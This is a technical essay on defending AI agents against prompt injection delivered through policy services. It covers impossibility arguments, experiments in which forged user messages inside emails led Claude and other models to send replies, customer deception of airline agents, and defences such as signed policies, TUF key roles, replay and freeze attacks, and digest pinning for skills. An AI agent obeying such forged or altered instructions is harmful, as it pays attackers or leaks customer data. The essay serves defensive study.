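Many defences treat prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, and rely on the model to keep the two apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this can't work in general, because agents often need to act on the content of outside text. In their example, an agent receives an email requesting a travel refund, and the sender says that the head of the department has approved it. If the agent ignores that statement, it will hold up genuine refunds, but if it accepts the statement, it will pay anyone who makes the same claim.

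Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which the sender may share it. They extend the theory to actions. An attacker can make a harmful action look appropriate by misrepresenting one of these five factors. An invented policy, for example, misrepresents the conditions under which the agent may act.

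A defender who refuses to believe such claims will sometimes reject true ones. Checks such as verifying the sender's identity or asking the user will settle some cases, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that each check covers only some of the unlimited range of situations attackers can invent.

They prove a limited version of this claim, which attack A illustrates well. Suppose that in one situation the shop has raised its refund limit to $5,000 for a product recall, and in another an attacker has raised it. If the agent sees exactly the same information in both, it must pay the $900 refund with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its chance of paying in the attack is *p*, and its chance of wrongly withholding the genuine refund is 1 − *p*, so

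P(pay | attack) + P(withhold | genuine) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. Making the model more intelligent or training it differently can change *p*, but can't reduce the sum of the two probabilities.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when the two situations look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that every deployment has such a pair of situations, and that further verification can remove a pair where one exists. The word "always" in their title therefore overstates their theorem.

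Their claim that attackers can choose from an unlimited range of situations is also more convincing for a general email assistant than for a refund agent, because the assistant has to judge claims from anyone about anything. The refund agent has one source of policy and may need to check only a few rules, so the shop could plausibly verify all of them. But the check must use something the attacker doesn't control, so confirming the service's domain would not be enough.

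The theorem also ignores how often each situation occurs and how much each error costs. Let *q* be the share of cases with a particular appearance that are attacks, *C_attack* the loss from acting in an attack, and *C_block* the loss from refusing a genuine request. The expected loss is

q · p · C_attack + (1 − q) · (1 − p) · C_block.

The agent does best to refuse every time if *q · C_attack* is greater than *(1 − q) · C_block*. Attack B easily meets this condition. A genuine refund policy would almost never contain such an order, so *q* is close to 1 and the shop loses very little by always refusing. Attack A is harder because genuine increases in the limit do happen. Instead of paying or refusing, the agent can ask a supervisor who knows whether the shop changed the limit, and the answer lets it distinguish a genuine increase from an attack. Asking causes a delay and takes some of the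 supervisor's time, which supports the more modest conclusion that an agent can't be both fully autonomous and fully safe when it has no way to check what it reads.

#### The experimental evidence for the argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also had a model write deceptive emails to an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked the assistant only to read or summarise messages, and the attacking model tried to get it to send a reply. The attacking model revised each email in response to feedback, making up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67%.

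The most effective emails included a forged earlier message from the user. In one scenario, the assistant at first identified a claim of permission as coming from the sender and declined to act on it. When the attacker put a similar claim into a message apparently written by the user, the assistant treated it as the user's instruction. Emails written to deceive Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on other models without changes. Of these emails, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

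The 96.7% rate is much higher than the competition's rates partly because the two were calculated differently. The competition counted every attempt separately, while this experiment counted a scenario as a success if any of up to 45 attempts worked. The task was also easier. The attacker only needed the assistant to send a reply and did not have to hide it, and the assistant's instructions told it to send appropriate emails without asking the user. Still, the first email from the attacking model succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the difference.

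The experiment suggests that models pay attention to who appears to have given an instruction, and that an attacker can exploit this. An attacker who controls the shop's policy service doesn't need to forge a message from someone the assistant trusts, as the attacker in the email tests did.

### What training can and cannot change

The best reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is that their theorem applies only to attacks that leave no clues, while most real attacks leave some that models can learn to notice. In the competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one. General ability doesn't seem to explain such differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues found only a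 weak overall relationship between ability and resistance, and concluded that a model's family and training mattered more.

Newer models can be better at resisting these attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. In Rashidi's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the 20 official-sounding instructions that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. It resisted in 11 of those trials, but in the other nine it answered without using any tools and never saw the instruction.

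Training against one kind of attack can leave a model weak against another. SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection, was much more likely than the original Llama model to send emails that the user had not authorised. In a separate test on 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent an email. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign-70B only 54.6%. Results from one older model don't show that training generally has such side effects, but they illustrate why a good score on familiar attacks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

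A policy service also gives an attacker an unusual advantage over even a well-trained model, because the attacker can test wordings in private and then deliver the best one to every agent that fetches the policy. Successful attacks in the competition didn't always work a second time on the same model, but for the Claude and GPT models they did at least half the time. If 500 shops ran agents on one such model and subscribed to the same service, a wording that had worked once in private might work on a large share of them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend adding defences outside the model, including designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

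The shop has another reason not to rely on training its agent to be suspicious. It also needs the agent to keep to the real policy when customers try to talk it into breaking it. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 simulated airline scenarios, each run four times. In each scenario, a customer wanted something that the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. GPT-4o gave in 42.5% of the time when the customer simply asked, and 70.0% of the time when the attacker studied the policy and planned a deception around it. The model is now old and the rates may have fallen, but any shop would want its agent to become firmer about policy. Attack A exploits that firmness, because the more faithfully the agent follows its policy, the more reliably it will pay the $900.

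## Signed policies

A model that strictly follows its refund policy will also strictly follow an altered one, so the shop needs software outside the model to reject altered policies before they reach it. Digital signatures let the software do this against several kinds of attacker. The shop's head of customer service approves a policy and signs it with a private key, and the agent's software refuses any policy without a valid signature. Someone who takes over the policy service can then delete or withhold policies, but can't write a new one that the agents will accept.

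### From approval to the model's context

A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes. If a program swaps the two entries in `{"limit": 200, "currency": "USD"}`, the settings mean the same thing but the signature no longer matches. To avoid this, the signer and the checker can both use the file exactly as saved, or both convert it to a standard form first. Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that applies enforced rules. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the program sorts the fields of structured files alphabetically before computing their digests, and uses all other files as they are. Prose is best left as it is, because spacing and punctuation can affect how a model reads it. The signer should also review the raw file, because an editor may not display a comment that the model will see.

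The server that delivers the policy must not have access to the private key, because anyone who took over the server could then use the key. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, forbids using "online keys", which a machine uses automatically, for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. The head of customer service could keep the key on a hardware token, sign the policy on a separate laptop, and upload it with its signature. The service would only store and deliver the signed policy.

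The public key has to reach the agent by a different route from the policy. Otherwise an attacker on the server could sign an altered policy with a new private key and send the matching public key with it. The shop can prevent this by including the public key in the agent's software at installation.

The software must then check the signature before any of the text enters the model's context. Under The Update Framework, an application can't open a downloaded file until the checks are complete. The model shouldn't do this check, because a statement in its context that a policy has a valid signature is only text, which an attacker could have written. The software should also pass on exactly the text it checked, because a signature over the whole policy is little help if the harness truncates the text afterwards.

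### What to sign besides the text

If the shop signs only the text, an attacker can reuse its old policies. Suppose the shop recalls a dishwasher in March, raises its limit from $200 to $5,000 in a signed policy, and returns to $200 in April. An attacker who takes over the service in June can deliver the March policy, whose signature is still valid. This replay attack has the same effect as attack A but requires no forgery.

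The shop may also run an agent for wholesale customers, with a genuine limit of $5,000. If the same person signs both policies, the attacker can send the wholesale policy to the retail agent. To prevent such substitutions, the shop must sign some facts about the policy along with its text.

| Signed field | Example | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Head of customer service | A courier whose key the agent trusts for delivery rules issues a refund policy |
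| Audience | Retail refund agent | The attacker delivers the wholesale agent's policy |
| Scope | Whether to refund, and how much | The refund manager's key signs a policy on sharing customer data |
| Version | 42 | The attacker delivers version 37, from the March recall |
| Expiry | Tomorrow, 09:00 | The attacker withholds version 43 |

These fields must be inside the signed bytes, or the attacker could simply edit them. Let *m* be the signed document, *σ* its signature and *pk* the public key of an issuer whom the shop trusts on this topic. The agent's software should accept the policy only if all of these hold:

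Verify(pk, m, σ) = true,
agent ∈ audience(m),
topic ∈ scope(m),
version(m) ≥ version_last,
now < expiry(m).

The version test requires a record of *version_last*, the highest version the software has already accepted. Many agents start in a clean copy of their software for each customer. Unless the shop stores *version_last* somewhere that outlasts the session, a new agent has nothing to compare with, and only the expiry date protects it from the March policy. The Update Framework requires clients to write this information to permanent storage.

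Withholding an update is harder to detect than replaying an old policy. Suppose an attacker takes over the service during the recall. When the shop signs the new $200 limit, the attacker keeps serving the $5,000 policy. The agents see nothing wrong, because that is the latest version they have seen. They can detect this only if the policy has an expiry date, so a policy for a recall should expire soon, even if the ordinary refund policy lasts much longer.

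Short signature lifetimes leave less time to repair a broken signing system. If the shop re-signs its policy every *R* hours and each signature lasts *E* hours, an attacker can hold back an update for at most *E* hours. But if the signing system breaks down just before it is due to re-sign, the agents' last valid policy expires after *E − R* hours. With *E* = 24 and *R* = 6, the shop has 18 hours to repair the signing system. After that, agents that fail closed will stop paying refunds, and agents that fail open will lose the protection of the expiry date.

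The software can use the scope field to confirm that a document labelled "refunds" came from somebody allowed to write about refunds, but it can't tell from the label whether the text keeps to that subject. If the refund manager signed a policy containing attack B's order to email customer records, the document would pass every test above. The scope field limits an agent's actions only if other software stops refund documents from causing anything except refunds.

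### Open Policy Agent's signed bundles

Open Policy Agent, which organisations already use, is an example. It fetches its rules and data from a remote server as a bundle, a compressed archive that it can load without restarting. Bundles carry enforced rules rather than policy text, but a bundle's data file could hold the shop's $200 limit or a passage of prose.

A signed bundle contains an extra file, `.signatures.json`, which lists every other file with its digest and carries a signature over the list. When a new bundle arrives, Open Policy Agent:

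1. checks the signature with a public key that the administrator supplied separately;
2. checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files, with none added or missing;
3. computes each file's digest and compares it with the list.

If any check fails, it reports the error and keeps using the bundle it already has. If an attacker changed the shop's refund limit from 200 to 5,000 on the server, the change would trigger an alert, and refunds would continue under the old limit.

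The signature can also include a scope, which must exactly match a value set by the administrator. The shop could use the scope as an audience field by giving its retail and wholesale agents different values. The documentation describes this comparison only for signatures that include a scope, so the shop should include one whenever it signs a bundle.

Open Policy Agent has less protection against replay. A signature can record its issuer and its time of creation, but the program ignores both during verification. A bundle can also carry a revision label, but none of the documented checks compares it with the previous bundle's label. An attacker could therefore serve the March bundle in June, and it would pass verification. The shop could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date in the bundle's signed manifest and adding a rule that refuses every refund after that date. It could also write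 its own verification code, which Open Policy Agent supports.

Some of the defaults and options are less cautious than the basic design:

- Unless an administrator configures signing, the program loads unsigned bundles without complaint.
- The permitted digest methods include MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same digest. Someone who prepared such a pair could get the harmless file signed and then swap in the other.
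- Delta bundles, which send small changes to the data instead of a whole new copy, don't support signing. A refund limit is just the kind of value that a shop might want to update this way.
- The sample signature in the documentation uses a method called HS256, in which the signer and the checker share one secret. An attacker who broke into any machine that checked such signatures could also forge them. The sample configuration uses a public key, which avoids the problem.

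A bundle also has room for only one signature at present, so the shop can't require two managers to sign the same policy.

### How The Update Framework divides the keys

The Update Framework fills most of these gaps. It can protect text files as well as programs, so an organization could use it for policies. It divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys belong |
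|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that agents should trust for each role | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each policy | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version of every list of policies | Offline |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the current snapshot | Online, for frequent automatic signing |

An agent's software starts with a trusted copy of the root list, updates it, and then checks the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and the policy, in that order. Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. The software rejects a list if its version number has gone down (a rollback) or if it has expired (a possible freeze, the specification's name for withholding updates).

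The snapshot stops an attack that signing each document separately would not. Suppose the shop moves its rule about supervisor approval from the refund policy to a separate approvals document, and issues new versions of both. An attacker could serve the new refund policy with the old approvals document. Both would be genuine and might both be unexpired, but neither would contain the rule. Because the snapshot specifies which versions belong together, the agent's software would reject the combination.

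The framework handles audience and scope mainly through file names. The retail agent asks for `retail/refunds`, and an attacker can't answer with the wholesale policy because its digest doesn't match the one the targets list gives for that name. The holders of the targets keys can also delegate part of their authority. The refund manager's key might be valid only for files under `retail/`, so someone who stole it couldn't replace the policy on customer data.

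The Update Framework lets an organization add its own fields to a file's signed entry. Morphir, an open-source project for business software, does this in its *Tool release metadata v1*, which relies on the framework for signatures, expiry and rollback protection. The specification also lets a client download from any of several mirrors without having to trust the mirror.

#### What a stolen key is worth

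The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it sits on a connected machine, but it gives a thief little power. A thief who also controls the server can keep signing timestamps for the current snapshot, which holds back updates until that snapshot expires, but can't introduce a new policy.

A stolen targets key is more serious, though it may not be enough alone. If the snapshot includes the digest of the targets list, a forged list won't match it, so the thief also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys. The specification makes that digest optional, but a shop using the framework for policies should include it, because without it the thief could give a forged list the same version number as the genuine one.

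If the targets key is stolen, the holders of the root keys sign a new root list that names a replacement. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an article by Sigstore, which provides signing tools for open-source software, compares the ordinary keys to a "daily driver". The root keys stay in separate places, and their holders bring them together only to approve a new set of keys.

The root keys can change too. Each new root list needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous list and enough from the keys in the new one. An agent that has been switched off for a year fetches every list it missed, in order, until it reaches the current one.

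A thief may also have raised the version numbers so high that every genuine update looks like a rollback. Replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys solves this, because the agent's software then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot and no longer compares updates with the inflated numbers.

Revoking a key takes effect only when the agents receive the new root list. An attacker who controls the server can withhold that list, and one who has also stolen the lower keys can keep issuing policies until the old list expires. If a shop's root list lasts a year, that could take up to a year. Unlike most software publishers, however, the shop runs the agents itself, so it can install the new list on them directly.

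If a thief steals enough root keys, The Update Framework offers no remedy within the system. The thief can sign a new root list naming only their own keys, and every agent will follow it. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have installed malware on the affected machines, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible. A refund agent that can't run downloaded programs would be easier to recover, because the shop could reinstall it with a new root list, but the shop would still lose the money the agent had already refunded.

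### How much a threshold helps

"Enough" keys means a threshold. Each role can have several keys, and the agent's software accepts a document only if a minimum number of different keys have signed it. Suppose three managers each hold a key, any two must sign, and a thief gets each key independently with probability *p* in a given year. The thief needs exactly two keys or all three, so the probability of failure is

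P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If *p* is 2%, this is 0.001176 + 0.000008 = 0.001184, or about 0.12%. With a single key, the risk would be 2%, about 17 times higher. The two-of-three rule also lets the shop keep signing policies if one manager loses a key. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk from theft to 0.0008%, but losing any one key would then stop the shop from issuing policies. If each manager had a 2% chance of losing a key, that would happen about 6% of the time.

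This calculation relies on independence, which shared infrastructure easily destroys. The three managers might keep their keys in the same cloud account, use laptops that the same administrator controls, or sign through the same web page. Let *c* be the probability of one event that exposes all the keys together. The total risk becomes

P_total = c + (1 − c) · P.

With *c* at 0.5%, the risk is about 0.62%, five times the earlier figure. Adding more keys to the same cloud account hardly helps, because it reduces *P* but not *c*. The shop would do better to separate the three keys it has.

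An attacker can also defeat a threshold by deceiving the signers, without stealing any keys. If all three managers read the policy in an editor that an attacker controls, the attacker can show them a $200 limit and have them sign a policy with a $5,000 limit. Two signatures add little protection if the second manager approves whatever the first one sends, and they take longer to collect than one, which matters when a recall starts on a Sunday.

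### Signatures in current agent standards

Agent standards differ in what publishers can sign, and none of those below makes every client check.

| Format | What a publisher can sign | Must the publisher sign? | Must the client verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent cards | The whole card | No | Recommended |
| MCP | No built-in method as of May 2026, according to the NSA | – | – |
| NVIDIA's agent skills | The whole skill folder | NVIDIA signs its verified skills | Left to the user |
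| Open Policy Agent bundles | Every file in a full bundle | No | Only if an administrator configures it |

Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to find each other and exchange work. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and gives the address for requests. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) points out that a card's descriptions and example prompts can end up in another agent's context, so a forged card could carry a prompt injection. An attacker could also copy a trusted card and change only the address.

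The protocol gained signatures in version 0.3, in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to compute them. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that publishers "may" sign their cards and that clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In standards documents, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside with good reason. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, supports both signing and checking, but according to AG2's *Card Signing*, developers have to turn on each one separately.

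A client that does verify the signature can still get the key from the wrong place. The card's signature may include a web address for the public key. An attacker who has taken over the server can sign a forged card with a new key and include an address that supplies the matching public key, and the signature will be valid. The specification also allows clients to keep their own store of trusted keys, which is much safer. Ghumare points out that a valid signature establishes the card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether to deal with whoever holds the key.

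A2A's verification steps don't compare the card's version with an earlier one or include an expiry date for the card, but they do forbid expired or revoked keys. A card can carry several signatures, so a publisher can sign with both the old and new keys while clients switch over. The proposal *A2A Trust* (IETF, September 2026) comes closer to a policy service. It defines a "dynamic policy document", which software must write out in a standard sequence of bytes, a step that prepares it for signing.

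For MCP, most of the work is still at the proposal stage. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft revised in August, would add signed messages, signed tool definitions and replay protection by wrapping MCP's existing messages, without changing the protocol itself. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit, so MCP developers don't have to follow it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signed record for each tool *t*:

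TAR(t) = Sign_sk(H(def(t)) ‖ version(t) ‖ timestamp ‖ deps(t)).

Here *H(def(t))* is the digest of the tool's definition, *deps(t)* is a digest of the other software it depends on, and ‖ joins the parts together. A log would keep every record, and clients would check the signature before each use of the tool. The record would reveal a change made to a tool's description on its way to the agent. But the signing key *sk* belongs to the server, so someone who took over the server might be able to sign a new record, leaving only the log as evidence. The record covers the tool's definition but not the text it returns, so the shop's refund policy, which arrives as returned text, would need its own signature.

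The July release of MCP may make signed definitions more practical. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) notes that a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, so a publisher could sign one list for every client in advance, away from the server.

Skills suit signing better because they are ordinary files. NVIDIA publishes a catalogue of skills with a signature file in each folder. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the instructions, scripts and reference files together, and strict verification fails if anyone has added a file since signing. Users have to install and run a separate verification program. NVIDIA tells them to download the certificate that verification relies on from its skills repository on GitHub. If they also get the skills there, an attacker who took over the repository could replace both.

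The signature also covers only the skill's folder. In AIR's experiment, the web page that the skill file pointed to changed but the file itself did not, so a signature on the skill would have stayed valid.

### Attackers that signing stops, and those it doesn't

How much signing helps depends on what the attacker can access. The table assumes that the shop signs all five fields from the earlier list, keeps the signing key off the server, and has its agents verify every policy.

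| Attacker's position | Effect of signing | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| On the network path | Prevents altered policies | Block updates until the current policy expires |
| In control of the server or domain | Prevents altered policies | Block updates, or replay an unexpired policy to agents that don't remember the latest version |
| Holding an author's account | Helps only if somebody else signs | Submit an altered policy and hope that the signer approves it |
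| Contributing to a shared service | Shows who wrote each entry, if contributors have their own keys | Publish harmful text under a valid signature |
| Holding the signing key or publishing pipeline | None, if one key is enough | Issue any policy that the key covers |

Signing policies helps most against an attacker who controls the server. The attacker can no longer rewrite policies and can at most keep an older one in force for a while.

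Signing doesn't prevent harmful changes by someone who is authorized to sign. An employee with a grudge can set the limit to $5,000 and sign the policy properly. If the policy editor signs automatically whenever somebody presses "save", anyone with a stolen password can do the same. Having a different person sign helps if they read the change.

The shop can also move signing out of the publishing pipeline by signing the finished document before it enters. An attacker who controls the pipeline then can't alter the document without invalidating the signature.

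On a shared service, what a signature shows depends on whose key signs each entry. If Context7 had signed all the documentation and rules it delivered, the malicious rules in ContextCrush would have had a valid Context7 signature. Separate keys for each library's owner would have identified the attacker's account but wouldn't have limited the instructions the rules could contain.

A valid signature also doesn't show that a policy is correct. If the head of customer service types $2,000 instead of $200 and signs the policy, every agent will accept the mistake. NVIDIA tells its own publishers to scan and review a skill before signing it, and warns users that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

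An experiment with signed tools suggests how much damage a trusted publisher can do. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 releases for five MCP servers and hid code in each that tried to leak data. All the releases had valid signatures from the expected publisher and did their advertised jobs. The researchers put unique markers in protected files and watched for them at destinations that weren't allowed to receive them. When a signature check and a fixed publisher key were the only protection, data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs. The agent itself forwarded the data in six of those runs, and the tools leaked it in the other 108.

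Aun and colleagues designed the releases to pass the signature check, so the figure shows that the check failed to stop a publisher who was the attacker, not how often signed tools are malicious. This has happened outside the laboratory, when a maintainer of XZ, a widely used compression tool, signed a release that contained a hidden backdoor.

Review before signing may work better for policies than for code. After the researchers disguised the code, an automated scan caught only one of the 52 harmful releases, and a short trial run caught 28. A manager who reads a two-page refund policy is much more likely to notice a $5,000 limit.

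### A forged approval with a valid signature

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker has the signing key. They built a system of four agents that worked on a database of 1,000 email records. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which gathered information. A Validator decided whether to approve the action, and an Executor carried it out. The 60 test tasks included 24 that the system should refuse.

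The Executor had two safeguards. The first was a signed token from the Validator, valid for one task and one use. The second was a policy oracle, Safin and colleagues' term for ordinary software that looked up whether the policy permitted the action, regardless of the Validator's decision.

In the main attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a program that approved everything. Because it held the signing secret, it could produce a valid token for each forged approval. They measured the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out:

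| Safeguards in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | Same as with no safeguards |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Signing gave no protection here because the attacker could produce valid signatures. The researchers write that a system that relies on signatures alone "inherits the privileges of whoever holds the key". The tokens used a shared secret, but public-key signatures would have failed too, because the attacker controlled the component that signed the tokens.

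The comparison of the two safeguards used 60 tasks per condition, one model and a single run. The policy check let no unsafe task through, but it was bound to refuse them all because it used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. They repeated the attack with a short list of permitted actions, written without using the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. However, the same team wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that an independent check can contain a compromised approver if its rules are right and the attacker can't change them.

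Signatures are meant to stop an attacker who doesn't have the secret. Safin and colleagues didn't test that kind of attacker, though they plan to in later work, so their results don't show that signatures are useless.

In another, weaker attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. The Validator was a language model in this test, and it never approved an unsafe task, with or without the other safeguards. But with both safeguards on, the fake approval also led it to block 49% of the legitimate tasks. Adding another model to remove such claims before they reached the Validator reduced this to 7%. The Validator then wrongly approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's checks stopped all of those. The fake approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might have caused more wrong approvals.

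The shop's equivalent of the policy check is a rule at the payment gateway that blocks any refund above, say, $500 without a supervisor's approval. If a thief stole the signing key and issued a policy with a $5,000 limit, the agent would accept the policy and request the $900 refund for the dishwasher, but the gateway would block it. The gateway's limit would have to be stored locally, where neither the policy service nor anyone holding the signing key could change it. The gateway would still allow refunds under a forged policy that raised the agent's limit only to $450, so the shop would lose some money, but no single refund could exceed $500 without a supervisor's approval.

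## Pinning the source and the version

A signature check accepts any policy the key holder signs, even one that nobody else has read. Pinning, which accepts only a source, version or digest chosen in advance, can be stricter. The shop's choice of which to pin determines what an attacker can still change.

| What the shop pins | What its agents accept | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
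| Web origin (in effect, the domain) | Anything served from that domain | The whole policy, by taking over the domain, the server or an author's account |
| Server key | Anything from a server that holds the matching private key | The whole policy, by taking over the server or an author's account |
| Version name, such as "refund policy 42" | Whatever the service supplies under that name | The text behind the name, if the service lets anyone reassign it |
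| Content digest | One exact file | Nothing in the file, but the attacker can withhold it or change pages it links to |

Pinning the origin keeps an agent from fetching its policy from a look-alike domain. Pinning the server's key also stops someone who registers the shop's expired domain, because the new owner doesn't have the old private key. But an intruder on the server can usually use that key. If the shop loses the key, it locks out its own agents, so it should also pin a spare.

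A version name may not identify fixed content. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), an essay on the sites that distribute agent skills, a skill's "version" usually means whatever its Git repository contains at the moment of download, so its author can change what later users get as version 1 with a single upload. Some registries also release a deleted name after a fixed period, so an attacker can know when it will be available to claim. OpenAI expects each new release of a plugin to have a new version number, but its *submission errors* shows that a publisher can confirm a choice to reuse the old one. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million skills and found that few declared a version to pin and 58.73% had a name that was not unique.

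*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends pinning a specific version instead of following the latest one, so that a compromised update doesn't spread automatically. This works if nobody can reassign the version name, or if the client records a digest with it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that lists a user's installed skills with a SHA-256 digest for each.

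### Trusting the origin: the Domain-Verified Skills draft

*Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026) makes the best case for pinning only the origin. It gives three reasons for letting a skill's web address establish its identity. Users can't easily tell whether a skill on somebody else's platform belongs to the brand it names. Brands have to maintain accounts on those platforms when they already have websites. Impostors can use a brand's name on an open platform to steal data.

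Under the protocol, a publisher declares a Trust Root, which is the beginning of a secure web address. An agent treats a skill as verified only if its full address starts with the Trust Root. A company with its own website can use its whole domain. On a shared platform such as GitHub, the Trust Root has to include the company's account name, because trusting all of GitHub would mean trusting every user on it. The Trust Root should also end in a slash, because otherwise one for the account "shop" would also match the account "shop-refunds".

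This is a sensible way to tell a real brand's skill from a fake. But the shop already knows where its refund policy comes from, and needs to know whether the text is what it approved. Zhou acknowledges that if an attacker compromises a domain, agents should consider every skill on it compromised. The protocol gives agents no way to detect that an attacker has done so. A Trust Root on GitHub also stays valid if the company renames its account and a stranger registers the old name.

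The protocol requires an agent to ask the user before it runs scripts, shell commands or API calls contained in a skill, but text can load without further consent once the user has activated the skill. Attack A would therefore get through, because it changes only a number in the text. Attack B is harder to classify, because the order to email customer records is text but obeying it means using a tool. In any case, the shop's refund agent runs unattended, so it has no user to ask.

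Zhou submitted the draft independently as an informational document, not as a proposed standard. It is dated 2 March 2026 and expired on 3 September.

### Cloudflare's skill index, and where the digest comes from

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, has proposed a way for a site to tell agents what skills it offers. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, by Jesus and Morrison, explains that the site publishes an index at a standard path, listing the skills and where to find them. Version 0.2.0, from March 2026, requires a SHA-256 digest for each skill's file, according to *Migrate skills discovery from v0.1 to v0.2*, a software project's upgrade plan. The first version had no digests. The Website Specification's *Agent Skills discovery* describes the proposal as a draft with early adoption.

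A client that follows the proposal computes the digest of each file it downloads and refuses the file if the result doesn't match the index. Let *m* be the file, *d* the digest in the index and *H* the SHA-256 method. The client accepts the file if

H(m) = d.

This check detects a file damaged in transit. But an attacker who controls the host can replace *m* with an altered file, *m′*, and *d* with *H(m′)*, so the check passes, as it would for a genuine update.

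If the client instead uses a digest that the shop saved when it approved the policy, the check fails. To pass it, the attacker would also have to change the saved digest, which is on a different system.

The proposal lets an index on one host point to a file on another. The digest then protects against a compromise of the file's host, as long as the index is safe. But keeping both on one host is more convenient, which encourages publishers to do so. The Website Specification lists its own skill at a path on the same host as the index, and *Ship agent skills like packages*, a guide by the software consultancy Evil Martians, recommends the same arrangement. If the index points to a file in somebody else's repository, the file can change after the publisher has advertised its digest, and every conforming client will then refuse it. Evil Martians avoid this by copying each skill to their own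 site and computing the digest there, but they point out that their system will also copy and hash malicious changes.

MCP has a similar arrangement. Its Skills extension became final on 13 September 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Arcade's *skills over mcp explained*, written while the extension was still a draft, describes how a server sends a list of its skill files with a digest and size for each. A client can use these to detect damage or an unexpected change in a copy it saved earlier. But the list comes from the same server as the files, so it can't reveal changes made by an attacker who controls both. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, presents it as an advantage that one edit on the server reaches every connected agent.

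OpenAI chose a stricter design for its plugin directory, described in *Submit plugins*. A developer first proves control of the server's domain by placing a token there. OpenAI then copies the server's skills and scans them, and the published plugin uses that copy. If the developer changes a skill on the server, users receive the change only after OpenAI scans and reviews it and the developer publishes the new version. An attacker who takes over the server therefore can't rewrite the published skills. This doesn't protect what the server's tools return, so a refund policy that arrives as a tool result could still change at any time.

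The shop can get much the same protection by keeping the approved digest in the repository that holds its agent's code, where a second person has to approve every change. Since a refund policy is short, the shop could store the whole text there too. It would then hardly need the policy service, except as a place for staff to write drafts. The main drawback of pinning a digest is that the service can no longer update the agents by itself.

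The agent must not be able to edit the saved digest, or a prompt injection could make it approve a new policy for itself. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a suitable rule for skills. A loaded skill stays fixed for the session, a person must approve any change the agent attempts, and the changed version must pass verification again before the next session.

A missing digest should also count as a failure. AgentSkills CLI, a program that installs skills, looks for Cloudflare's current index and, if it can't find one, tries the path used by the older version. That fallback helps with old websites, but a client that enforces a pin should still reject a file published without a digest.

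### Links that lead out of pinned text

A digest, like a signature, covers the bytes of a link but not the page it points to, so it would not have stopped AIR's experiment.

Such links are common. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or about 12%, relied on at least one outside source of instructions that might change. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only skills that fetch outside code or instructions and act on them while running. These made up 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and 21% of malicious samples. Most skills with such links are presumably benign, but a digest alone protects their users no better than it would have protected AIR's users.

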